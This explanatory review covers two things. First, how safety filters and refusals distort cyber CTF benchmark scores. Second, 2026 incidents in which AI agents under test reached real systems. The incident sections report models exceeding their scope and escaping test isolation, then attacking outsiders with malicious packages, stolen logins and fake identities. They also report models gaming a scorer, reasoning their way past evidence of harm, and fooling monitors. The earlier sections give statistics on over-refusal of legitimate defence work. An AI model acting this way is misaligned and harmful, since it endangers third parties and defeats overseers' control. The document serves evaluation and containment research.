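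CyberDualEval's requests are technical and don't describe a criminal plan, which may also help explain the 99.5%. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that the company trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and uses separate classifiers to detect suspicious activity. A model trained this way may answer a technical request that a classifier trained to recognise exploit development might block.

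Filter stops accounted for 43 of Terra's 44 refusals when no purpose was stated, so the drop under the lab wording must have come mostly from fewer such stops. The filter may have responded to the wording itself, or the wording may have changed how Terra worked and what it wrote, which then triggered the filter less often. The refusal counts can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither requires Terra to have decided that it had permission.

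Filters can also intervene late in a run. Across the full benchmark, Terra used an average of 367,169 tokens before a refusal, Opus 4.8 used 246,873, and GPT-6.1 Sol used 262. Saebo and colleagues found 12 refused runs that had already left a working proof of concept or exploit on the machine, eight from Opus 4.8 and four from Terra. A tester who counted refusals without checking the files would record these successful attacks as safe outcomes.

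A single refusal rate also hides differences between providers. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 150 real security questions from an online forum and sorted the results into model refusals, provider blocks, limited answers and full answers. On high-risk questions, GPT-5.6 Sol stood out for provider blocks and GPT-5.6 Luna for limited answers. In a CTF, a limited answer earns no flag and can be mistaken for a lack of skill.

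Yang and colleagues also found that models treat identical requests differently depending on the earlier conversation. Models fully answered 50 ambiguous questions between 57.8% and 81.0% of the time, depending on the kind of history, compared with 75.3% when the question came first. The rate for clearly harmless questions hardly changed. The histories were artificial, and the effects may depend on their wording. But a CTF agent works from a long record of its own earlier steps, so its later behavior could depend on whether its harness keeps an early refusal in that record.

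### Scores with and without safeguards

GPT-6 Astra completed no proofs of concept or exploits in CyberDualEval. With its safeguards off, it took over AISI's hardened Zero Energy network in all 11 completed runs. Its score of zero in CyberDualEval therefore almost entirely reflects OpenAI's filter rather than the model's skill.

The three open-weight models in CyberDualEval were hardly filtered. Out of 1,290 requests each, GLM 5.3 had no refusals, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had five and MiMo V2.6 Pro had ten. They completed between 59.3% and 63.6% of the risky requests that have an automatic check, while five closed-weight models completed none. These figures measure how much risky help a user can get from each model as its provider currently offers it, so the gap doesn't show that the open-weight models are much better hackers.

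Leaving out refused requests only partly solves the problem, because the two models accepted different mixtures of work. Opus 4.8 accepted some requests for proofs of concept, while Opus 5.5 accepted none. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 78.1% of the safe requests it accepted and Opus 4.8 on 60.3%, which suggests that Opus 5.5 is more capable, but a fair comparison of ability needs either to use only requests that both models accepted or to switch off both models' safeguards.

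Filters can distort scores in less obvious ways:

- The provider may substitute another model. OpenAI's classifiers send high-risk requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyber tasks. Saebo and colleagues stop a run when this kind of substitution happens, but a harness that carried on would credit the stronger model with flags found by the weaker one.
- The result may depend on the route. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the safeguards on its programming interface differ from those in Codex, its coding agent. Two testers could use the same model and prompt but encounter different filters.
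- One attempt may affect the next. OpenAI may temporarily limit access to a model after repeated signs of suspicious activity. A tester running hundreds of hacking challenges from one account could trigger this, so later attempts would fail because of earlier ones. Pass@k assumes that attempts are independent.
- Checks can use up time. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* warns that a check may delay an answer or prevent it from appearing. A delay could matter in a test with a time limit for each challenge.

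Published scores come from tests run under different conditions. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with all safeguards off, while Kassianik and colleagues counted refusals as failures. If a filtered model beats an unfiltered one, that is good evidence that it is more capable on those tasks, since the filter could only have lowered its score. If the filtered model loses, the tester can't tell which model is more skilled without knowing how many runs the filter stopped.

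### Requests from a student defence contest

CyberDualEval's researchers wrote their own requests, while *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used 2,390 requests from people working under pressure in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. In this official US event, student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the three models tested refused 12.2% overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

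The models refused 30.5% of requests containing attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. They also refused more often when a request stated authorisation, for example by mentioning the defending team or the competition (21.8% against 11.6%). Campbell and colleagues conclude that statements of authorisation backfire, perhaps because so many are false that models have learned to distrust them. If such statements also backfired in CTF prompts, telling a model about the contest would lower its score.

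The comparisons don't establish this. The 30.5% and 11.2% refusal rates come from different requests, although the paper describes the neutral ones as equivalent in meaning. Students may have used attack words, or mentioned their authorisation, mainly when asking for something sensitive. Attack words also explain few of the refusals. The reported rates imply that about 118 requests contained them and that the models refused 36 of those. The other 255 refusals, 88% of the total, were of requests without attack words.

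Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict which requests the models would refuse. A classifier that used only the presence of attack vocabulary or a statement of authorisation ranked a refused request above an answered one 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A classifier that used a numerical summary of the whole text did so 83% of the time. The researchers accept that the models respond more to overall meaning than to individual words.

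The highest refusal rate in the study, 50.0%, was for requests with both attack vocabulary and a statement of authorisation. Judging from the other percentages, there were only about ten such requests, and the models refused five. With attack vocabulary alone, the models refused about 31 of 108 requests. A difference that large could easily arise by chance when one group is so small.

The automatic refusal detector may exaggerate the effect of vocabulary. It searches for set phrases, including warnings such as "potentially malicious", so it would count a full explanation of a piece of malware as a refusal if the answer used that phrase to describe a file. People checked 200 responses and found refusals in 35%, compared with 50% for the detector. The two agreed on 80% of responses, which means that about 35 of the detector's 100 refusals were wrong and it missed about five real ones. Answers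 about attacks are more likely to contain such warnings, so false refusals may be concentrated in the group with the higher refusal rate.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers had a model rewrite requests to remove any mention of authorisation. This is a better test because the technical task should stay the same. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which would be about ten fewer refusals. However, Campbell (2026) says in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* that the team rewrote requests that models had refused. If the team reran only those, the refusal rate could not have risen, because requests that models had already answered were not tested again.

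The fall to 13.7% means the models again refused about 63% of the rewritten requests. Models answer somewhat randomly, so they might also have answered a third of the original requests on a second try. Campbell and colleagues report no rerun of the unchanged requests to rule this out. In their one published example, the rewrite changed other details too and still described the work as part of a security challenge. A convincing test would rewrite all the requests that mention authorisation, including those the models had answered, and run both versions several times.

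The results are even weaker evidence about CTF wording in particular. The detector for authorisation groups "ctf" and "competition" with terms such as "authorized" and "pentest", and the study gives no separate figure for contests. The list also contains "defender", which would match a question about Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program. All three models date from 2024 and answered single questions, whereas a CTF agent works through many steps.

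### Toy targets and realistic ones

Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite effect in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*. Their Cybersecurity Refusal Framework includes 20 challenges with flaws planted in web pages. In the easy mode, the page only demonstrates the flaw. In the medium mode, it looks like part of the website of a real organisation in government, healthcare, energy or transport, sectors that Jones and colleagues think models should always refuse to attack.

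They ran eight models five times on each challenge. Several of them refused far more often when the target was an obvious toy.

| Model | Refusals in easy mode | Refusals in medium mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% |

Differences between the prompts explain much of this puzzle. In both modes, the model saw the web address of a real organisation. The easy prompt asked it to look for vulnerabilities and exploit any it found as far as possible, and mentioned no limits. The medium prompt described a professional assessment and restricted testing to a particular part of the site. A model that judged the request mainly by the address and the instructions would treat the easy prompt as a request for an unlimited attack on a hospital and the medium prompt as a request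 for a limited security test.

The page and the prompt changed together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Jones and colleagues emphasise the stated limits, which models often cited when asked afterwards why they had complied. Such explanations are weak evidence, because in a third mode, where models only had to plan a test of a real website, 69% of the explanations mentioned a defensive purpose that was not in the prompt. Testing the bare page with the detailed prompt, and the realistic page with the short one, would separate the two effects.

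The models did not generally mistake the medium targets for mock-ups. When the researchers asked partway through a run, Opus 4.5 identified the target as a live site 85% of the time, yet it never refused. The Gemini models often kept looking for a flag after finding the vulnerability, although no prompt mentioned one. Jones and colleagues attribute this to the models' familiarity with CTFs.

The easy mode also shows that refusals can dominate a score. Jones and colleagues multiply the share of challenges a model solves on an ordinary test server by the share it doesn't refuse when given the real address. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 74% on this measure and Opus 4.5 scores 13%. Dividing each score by the share that model didn't refuse gives a solve rate of roughly 85% for both, so nearly the whole gap comes from refusals.

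These results conflict with those from the student contest only if a statement of authorisation has the same effect everywhere. One study used a brief mention of a competition in a chat, the other used a detailed description of what an agent may test, and their models are about a year apart. Both studies also have flaws that could explain their results even if authorisation had no effect. CyberDualEval has the best design of the three because it changes the introduction while keeping the task the same, and its results suggest that the effect depends on the model and its filter.

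### Judging the request or its context

Researchers also disagree about whether a stated purpose should make any difference. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, argue that it mostly shouldn't. They gave three leading models two requests for the same actions, one with an openly malicious introduction. All three refused the malicious version and complied with the other, although complying with either would help a criminal equally. A refusal policy that depends on the introduction mainly stops attackers who admit what they are doing, because models can't check most stated purposes and people can describe a real attack as a contest.

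Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at Irregular, propose judging a request on five properties instead:

- how much of an attack the response would carry out
- how much harm the attack could do
- how much expertise the response supplies
- how much the response could improve someone's defences
- how often legitimate users make such requests

Linder and colleagues leave it to each company to decide how to combine the five factors. A strict policy might allow only requests with low potential harm and at least a moderate defensive benefit, while a more permissive one would use all five. In one example, they compare a request for help making a program start automatically on a Windows computer with a request to do the same on a particular network device. Standard lists of attack techniques put both in the same category, but they rate the second as riskier because it requires more expertise,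 is less common in legitimate work and concerns equipment where an intrusion is harder to detect.

This approach fits CTFs badly. A binary exploitation challenge can require the same technical work as an attack on a real server, but it is harmless because the target is a container nobody depends on. A policy that considers only the technical content has to treat the two alike. CyberDualEval includes Cybench challenges in its exploit phase, which its researchers say every well-aligned model should refuse. A model would therefore lose a point in CyberDualEval for much the same exploit that earns it a point in Cybench.

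Jones and colleagues would reach the opposite conclusion about those challenges. They want a model to examine the target before deciding whether to help. It should always help with CTF servers, always refuse to attack the four kinds of critical infrastructure, and judge most other targets by context. This protects contests and ordinary security work, but only if the model can identify its target and acts on what it learns. In their tests, only 18 of 800 medium-mode runs showed the behaviour they wanted, in which a model examined the site and then refused. They also acknowledge that a model can't reliably verify authorisation, and that a user could forge any document it asked to see.

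Judging requests by their content can also fail, because an attacker can split a job into small requests that look harmless individually. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that their framework, which rates one request at a time, may miss such attacks. Looking at the whole conversation, which is a form of context, would help. Ratings are also partly a matter of opinion, as the disagreements among CyberDualEval's experts show.

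The strongest objection to relying on context applies mainly to claims that anyone can type, and much less to information that a provider has checked. Campbell argues that authorisation should reach a model as a signal from the surrounding system instead of as text in the prompt. Linder and colleagues suggest giving verified users wider access and setting stricter limits for anonymous ones. Under such a system, a contest organiser or a laboratory could register in advance and run its challenges without searching for wording that the filter accepts. The provider would still have to watch for misuse by verified users, and a student without institutional backing might find it harder to get help with a legitimate contest.

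## Models told they were in a contest that reached real systems

A contest framing affects whether a model starts work, and it may also lead the model to treat real targets as mock-ups. In 2026, models taking CTF tests attacked real companies and people while describing these targets as part of the exercise. The testers had turned off the provider filters, so the models' own judgement was almost the only safeguard.

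Investigators could not observe the models' beliefs directly, so they inferred them from the models' written reasoning, answers to questions and actions, which were often inconsistent with each other.

### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed.

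All four incidents happened in CTF challenges that Irregular had built. Every prompt said that Claude had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration, it did. None of the prompts said which systems were in scope or where Claude could look for the flag.

| Model | Why it looked beyond its target | What it took the real systems to be | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It planned to publish a malicious software package that a simulated employee would install | A simulated internet | It ran out of time while preparing another package |
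| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | A sealed copy of the internet, with other contestants' targets on it | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't find the flag, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | A real company that was part of the exercise | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding |
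| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, and its attempts to give up failed | Machines belonging to the exercise | It used up its token budget |

Mythos 5's package ran on 15 outside machines in the hour or less before PyPI, the public registry for Python software, removed it. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One firm's machine leaked login details, which Mythos 5 used to get into that firm's database. In its July report, Anthropic rated the damage from Opus 4.7 as the most serious, because that model's four runs reached several hundred rows of a company's data.

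The first search found six affected runs out of 141,006. In three of the four incidents, Claude looked elsewhere only after it had failed to get the flag from the intended target. The rate among runs with such a failure could be much higher than the overall rate, but Anthropic doesn't report it.

### AISI's incident

A few days later, AISI found a similar problem in its own tests, where it had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one cyber challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of those runs, or 21% of its 43 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol for one of its 35. The difference between the two models is less certain than it looks, because the runs were not independent: one agent left accounts and instructions online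 that later agents found and used.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that the attempt caused harm.

AISI had not told the agents to limit their use of the internet or to leave people alone. In some runs, a badly configured prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the behavior, because agents sometimes acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

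Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if the organisers had invented them. A false statement about internet access can't explain this either, because these agents were meant to be online.

### The Hugging Face incident and its different cause

OpenAI's incident also began in a cybersecurity test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of its research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An internal research model did most of this.

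The benchmark was ExploitGym, which asks a model to write a working exploit for a known vulnerability, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Hugging Face reported that the only customer data the agents accessed were solutions to challenges from ExploitGym and another benchmark, CyberGym, so the attack looks like a search for answers.

An outside investigation found a different main motive, which was to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the transcripts at OpenAI's offices for the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had shared an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and an estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's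 targets can't be exploited through the intended flaw.

The agents had also found a way to compute their flags without attacking anything. They didn't submit these flags, because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the computed flags would have earned full marks.

Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the group. The models in Anthropic's tests reached the internet along a path somebody had left open, whereas OpenAI's technical report says its agents exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to get out of their test environment. The Hugging Face attack is therefore useful evidence about impossible tasks and weak isolation, but it doesn't show that a model will attack a real target because it thinks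 the target is fake.

The finding about motive is somewhat uncertain. Wijk and colleagues had six days and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol agents for the analysis. They describe these agents as often unreliable, and about 5% of the attackers were also GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What a reasonable solver could have believed

If a solver is told there is no internet access, that is good evidence that everything within reach is simulated. Test designers also add realistic details on purpose, so one convincing website should not be enough to change the solver's mind, though it is unclear how much evidence should be.

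Suppose a solver starts with odds of 99 to 1 that its surroundings are simulated. Each new observation multiplies the odds that they are real by

(chance of the observation on the real internet) / (chance of the observation in a simulation)

If seven independent observations are each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, they multiply the odds of being on the real internet by 2^7 = 128, raising them from 1 to 99 to 128 to 99. But if the solver assumes that the simulation is a perfect replica, every observation is equally likely in both, so none can change the odds.

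Mythos 5 often reasoned as if it were in such a replica. For instance, when security scanners installed its package, it assumed they were scripted parts of the exercise. It also treated the 2026 dates on the systems as proof of staging, although it really was 2026.

To test whether the model could have read the evidence differently, Anthropic showed fresh instances of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident separately and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. These instances classified 79% of the outputs as real. In the original run, Mythos 5's reasoning clearly identified incoming evidence as real only about 1% of the time, described it as part of the simulation 72% of the time, and did not address the question the remaining 27% of the time.

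The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the fresh instances had to answer a question that the original model was never asked. This explains little of the gap, because even if we exclude the cases where the original model took no position, it called the evidence real less than 2% of the time. Second, the original model had been told it had no internet access, and the fresh instances had not. This matters more, since a solver that has been told it is offline should be slower to call something real. But the prompt becomes a weaker reason to believe that as contrary evidence builds up over hundreds of actions.

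The internal research model tried harder to find out whether the internet was real, spending roughly 50,000 tokens on tests, but wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Fresh instances judged 66% of the evidence from this period to be real, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. When Anthropic replayed the period, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

### Replaying the incident with different evidence

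To find out whether a belief caused an action, an investigator can change the evidence and see whether the action changes. Resampling does this with a recorded transcript:

1. The investigator cuts the transcript off just before an important decision.
2. The investigator may edit what the model has seen, for instance by adding a sign that a website is real.
3. The model continues from that point many times, for one turn or several. In longer replays, another model makes up the tool outputs, so nothing reaches a real system.
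4. A grading model records how often the action occurs, and the investigator compares the rates with and without the edit.

Everything before the edit stays the same, so a clear difference in the rates must come from the edit. However, the replays all start from one incident and keep whatever the model had already done. Running more of them gives a better estimate of what Mythos 5 would do at that moment, but provides little evidence about other situations.

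Anthropic first varied the strength of the evidence that the target was real. In replays from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package, stronger evidence raised the share in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside its test environment in about 45% of replays either way. In replays from an earlier point, before it had done any harm, it did so 74% to 89% of the time, however strong the evidence was.

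An unambiguous notice had much more effect. When Anthropic added one line to a tool's output stating that the machine was live on the public internet and was not a replica, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route. In 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated place to publish instead. The model apparently avoided a target that was certainly real, but a strong possibility that the target was real was not enough to stop it.

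In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less without any new evidence. Across all the cases in which it admitted some risk and was then asked this question, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. It was about twice as likely to admit possible harm when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read (27% versus 13%).

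Anthropic also looked for the belief in the model's internal activity, using tools that translate this activity into text. In 19% of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated, the translation suggested that they were real. These tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence.

### A reminder about scope

The edits so far changed the evidence about whether the systems were real. Anthropic also told Mythos 5, in an inserted message, that only the systems named in its task were in scope and that it must not interact with any others.

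| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

Anthropic attributes the decline to momentum, the model's tendency to continue what it has been doing. The figures may exaggerate how quickly a reminder wears off, because the turns after it appear to come from the original run, in which Mythos 5 had received no reminder. If so, the edited transcript shows a model that has already ignored its instructions for three turns, and a model may copy that example. In practice, most runs would have stopped as soon as the reminder arrived.

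Opus 4.7 shows most clearly that a model can believe its target is real and still believe it has permission to attack. In 89% of its answers, it said that the company it was attacking was real, and in 75% it said that it was authorised to attack, assuming that the organisers had made an arrangement with the company. Anthropic tested both beliefs by editing the transcript.

| Edit | Replays in which Opus 4.7 accessed the real site | Replays with scans, changes or attempts to get past a login |
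|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the site forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

Giving Opus 4.7 more proof that the company existed made no real difference, because the model already believed it did. Evidence that the model lacked permission stopped most of the attacks. When asked who had authorised it, the model said every time that nobody had, but in replays without that question it considered authorisation only 1.5% of the time.

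### AISI's edited replays

AISI used a related method for its own incident, as described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Its researchers compacted the transcript at the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, then edited the resulting summary. They first replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real.

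The model started from each edited summary and either resumed the task for up to 50 turns with simulated tools or answered direct questions. The researchers ran the task 25 times at each of nine levels, from no added statements to all 16.

Given about four of the 16 statements about its target, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in all 25 runs even when given all 16. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. As with Opus 4.7, a prohibition changed the model's behaviour far more than facts about its target did. The prohibition was still not fully reliable, and three failures in 25 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3% to 31%.

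Other models showed the same mismatch. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and slight or absent for the others.

These results do not establish that the models knowingly harmed people. The models were asked about harm in separate runs from the attacks, and asking may make a model consider something it would otherwise have ignored. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack contained explicit reasoning about harm. In many of the others, the model may not have thought about the consequences, which is still dangerous but is a different problem.

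Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the models' reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. They listed 15 they considered clearly invalid, and Mythos 5 used these more often than any other model. In 90% of its answers, it cited as evidence a project file meant for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have one. Every invalid reason supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would let the attack go ahead.

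Some of these reasons for treating the target as fake came from the contest framing itself. In Mythos 5's case, 34% of answers included the argument that an exercise must have a reliable solution, so the organisers must control the maintainer. And 17% included the argument that a genuine contest would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer couldn't be one. Both arguments depend on the assumption that the attack was the intended solution.

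### One hundred simulated challenges

AISI's researchers generated 100 scenarios to see whether the behaviour extended beyond one incident. In each, a model received a cyber challenge with a target described as in scope, along with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Another model, Opus 5, simulated the surrounding world. The researchers recorded how far each of eight models went towards attacking outsiders through software those outsiders maintain or use.

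| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main stated reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
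| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra is too large to be luck. Even if repeated runs of the same scenario added no information, so that each model effectively had only 100 runs, the gap would be about four standard errors. The differences at the bottom of the table mean little, since 0.3% of 300 runs is a single run.

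GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but the reasons it gave were mainly practical obstacles, so it might have tried in an easier scenario. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs the model filled its available memory before the planned end.

### Models that suspect a simulation or a test

Simulated experiments protect outsiders, but they create a problem for studying how a model acts when it believes its surroundings are real or fake. If a model correctly concludes that they are fake and this makes it more willing to attack, the experiment overstates the danger. A model may also suspect that someone is testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, and behave better than it otherwise would, in which case the experiment understates the danger.

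GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of the runs that its tool results were made up, so AISI left it out of the main analysis of the edited replays. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models.

The second problem makes it hard to tell whether newer Claude models have improved. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Later Claude models did so much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the decline in attacks came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

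Anthropic's simulation shows how far the rates depend on the set-up. It built CTF challenges whose only solution lay outside the stated scope and counted severe actions such as breaking into a third party's system, deceiving someone or faking an identity. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one such action 82% of the time, Mythos 5.1 33% and Opus 5 31%. AISI's rates for the two newer models were 1% or less. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, made every task impossible within the rules and used an auditing model that tried to provoke bad behaviour. In both experiments, Mythos 5 behaved much worse than its successors, but neither experiment gives the rate to expect in ordinary CTF runs.

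In every harmful run of Anthropic's simulation, the model described at least part of the situation as fake. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the machines were real but decided the people were bots or actors. These results are consistent with a model causing harm because it mistakenly believes a situation is fake, but also with a model looking for an excuse before acting. They can't distinguish between these explanations because the situation was simulated, so the belief that it was fake was correct.

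The results are also uncertain because both teams used language models to classify the transcripts, and Anthropic says it could not check every result by hand. AISI used Opus 5 to simulate the challenges and classify the runs, even though Opus 5 was one of the eight models it was testing. Grading errors should affect comparisons between edited and unedited replays less than they affect absolute rates, since a grader is likely to make similar mistakes on both kinds of replay.

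### From an operational failure to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet access, so they believed, arguably with good reason, that the systems they found were simulated. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest of the three models stopped when it recognised a real company.

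Later experiments were less encouraging. When Anthropic replayed the moment of recognition, the internal research model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. The figure would be lower if a model that continues once is likely to keep continuing. Adding a statement to the model's reasoning that the company was real made it stop every time, so the model would stop if it concluded that the company was real, but it seldom reached that conclusion.

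By September, Anthropic had changed its explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, meaning they interpreted evidence in ways that justified what they were doing, and for recklessness, meaning they were willing to continue a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic still thinks proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

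AISI's researchers reached a similar view of Mythos 5 and called the fault "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task, though they lack the training data to test this.

The later reading fits the evidence on Mythos 5 better. If an honest mistake had been the main cause, strong evidence that the systems were real should have reduced the attacks as well as changed what the model said. A careful tester who saw even a 5% chance of attacking a real company would stop and check. The July reading still explains part of what happened. The false statement about internet access gave the models a reason to doubt what they saw, and an unambiguous correction stopped Mythos 5's original plan.

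The explanation also differs between models. Opus 4.7 was mostly right about whether the systems were real but wrong about what it was allowed to do. The early version of Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated, but assumed that the machines it found were part of the exercise. It also tried to abandon the task eight times, so it does not seem to have been determined to get the flag at any cost.

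METR's published findings concern OpenAI's agents, which knew they were going out of scope. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff, and AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR. These outside reviews matter because Anthropic and AISI were each investigating a failure in their own tests.

Anthropic found no single cause in training. It notes that many training environments are simulations, so a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. Anthropic also removed some exercises that taught respect for boundaries from Mythos 5's training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy. It now considers the removal a mistake. A version trained with a wider set of such exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

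### Wording a test prompt

These experiments suggest that a CTF prompt should put more weight on scope than on whether the target is real. A rule that limits the model to named systems applies even if the model is wrong about the rest of the internet. But Anthropic now looks to have been too optimistic in July, when it thought a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether. AISI's scenarios named an in-scope target, and Mythos 5 still tried to attack outsiders in 60% of runs. ExploitGym's instruction that only the intended vulnerability would count also failed to stop OpenAI's agents.

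The timing of the rule probably matters too. Mythos 5 published its package about 1,400 actions into the run, long after it would have read any rule in the opening prompt. A harness could repeat the scope at intervals and after every memory summary. Nobody has yet tested whether this works over a whole run, since the replays added reminders only after the model had chosen its plan.

Testers should also avoid telling a model that it is offline unless they have checked every route to the internet. A false statement gives the model a reason to dismiss evidence that it has reached a real system. An accurate prompt may make the model more cautious and lower its score, so testers would need to use the same wording for every model they compare.

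Giving models a working way to end a broken task would also help. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with an instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty, and the model did so every time within four turns of discovering that its target had gone down. When Anthropic offered the same option during the later period of doubt about the internet, the model took it within ten turns only 40% of the time, so testers should offer it from the start. The option could also lead a model to abandon a hard but solvable challenge, so testers should count these exits separately from failures, as they should with refusals.

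Some of the pressure comes from unsolvable tasks. AISI is adding checks that each challenge can be solved by the intended route. These checks are harder to do for benchmarks built on real vulnerabilities, such as ExploitGym.

### Containing the test

Good wording can't replace a barrier that the model doesn't control. AISI now requires a positive reason for granting internet access and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring to its ranges. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices.

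In OpenAI's incident, the test environment looked isolated, but agents escaped through an internal service that supplied them with software packages. The same service let them exchange messages. A sealed test therefore also has to prevent agents from communicating through shared services, or runs that the testers treat as independent may influence each other.

Monitoring can fail for the same reason that the models did. Anthropic afterwards ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, and it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Another system, which blocks dangerous actions in Claude's coding tool, would have stopped 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run looked unusually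 like an ordinary CTF, and the system had been instructed to allow intended CTF activity. A monitor for such tests needs a list of authorised systems to check each action against, instead of relying on the model's account of where it is.
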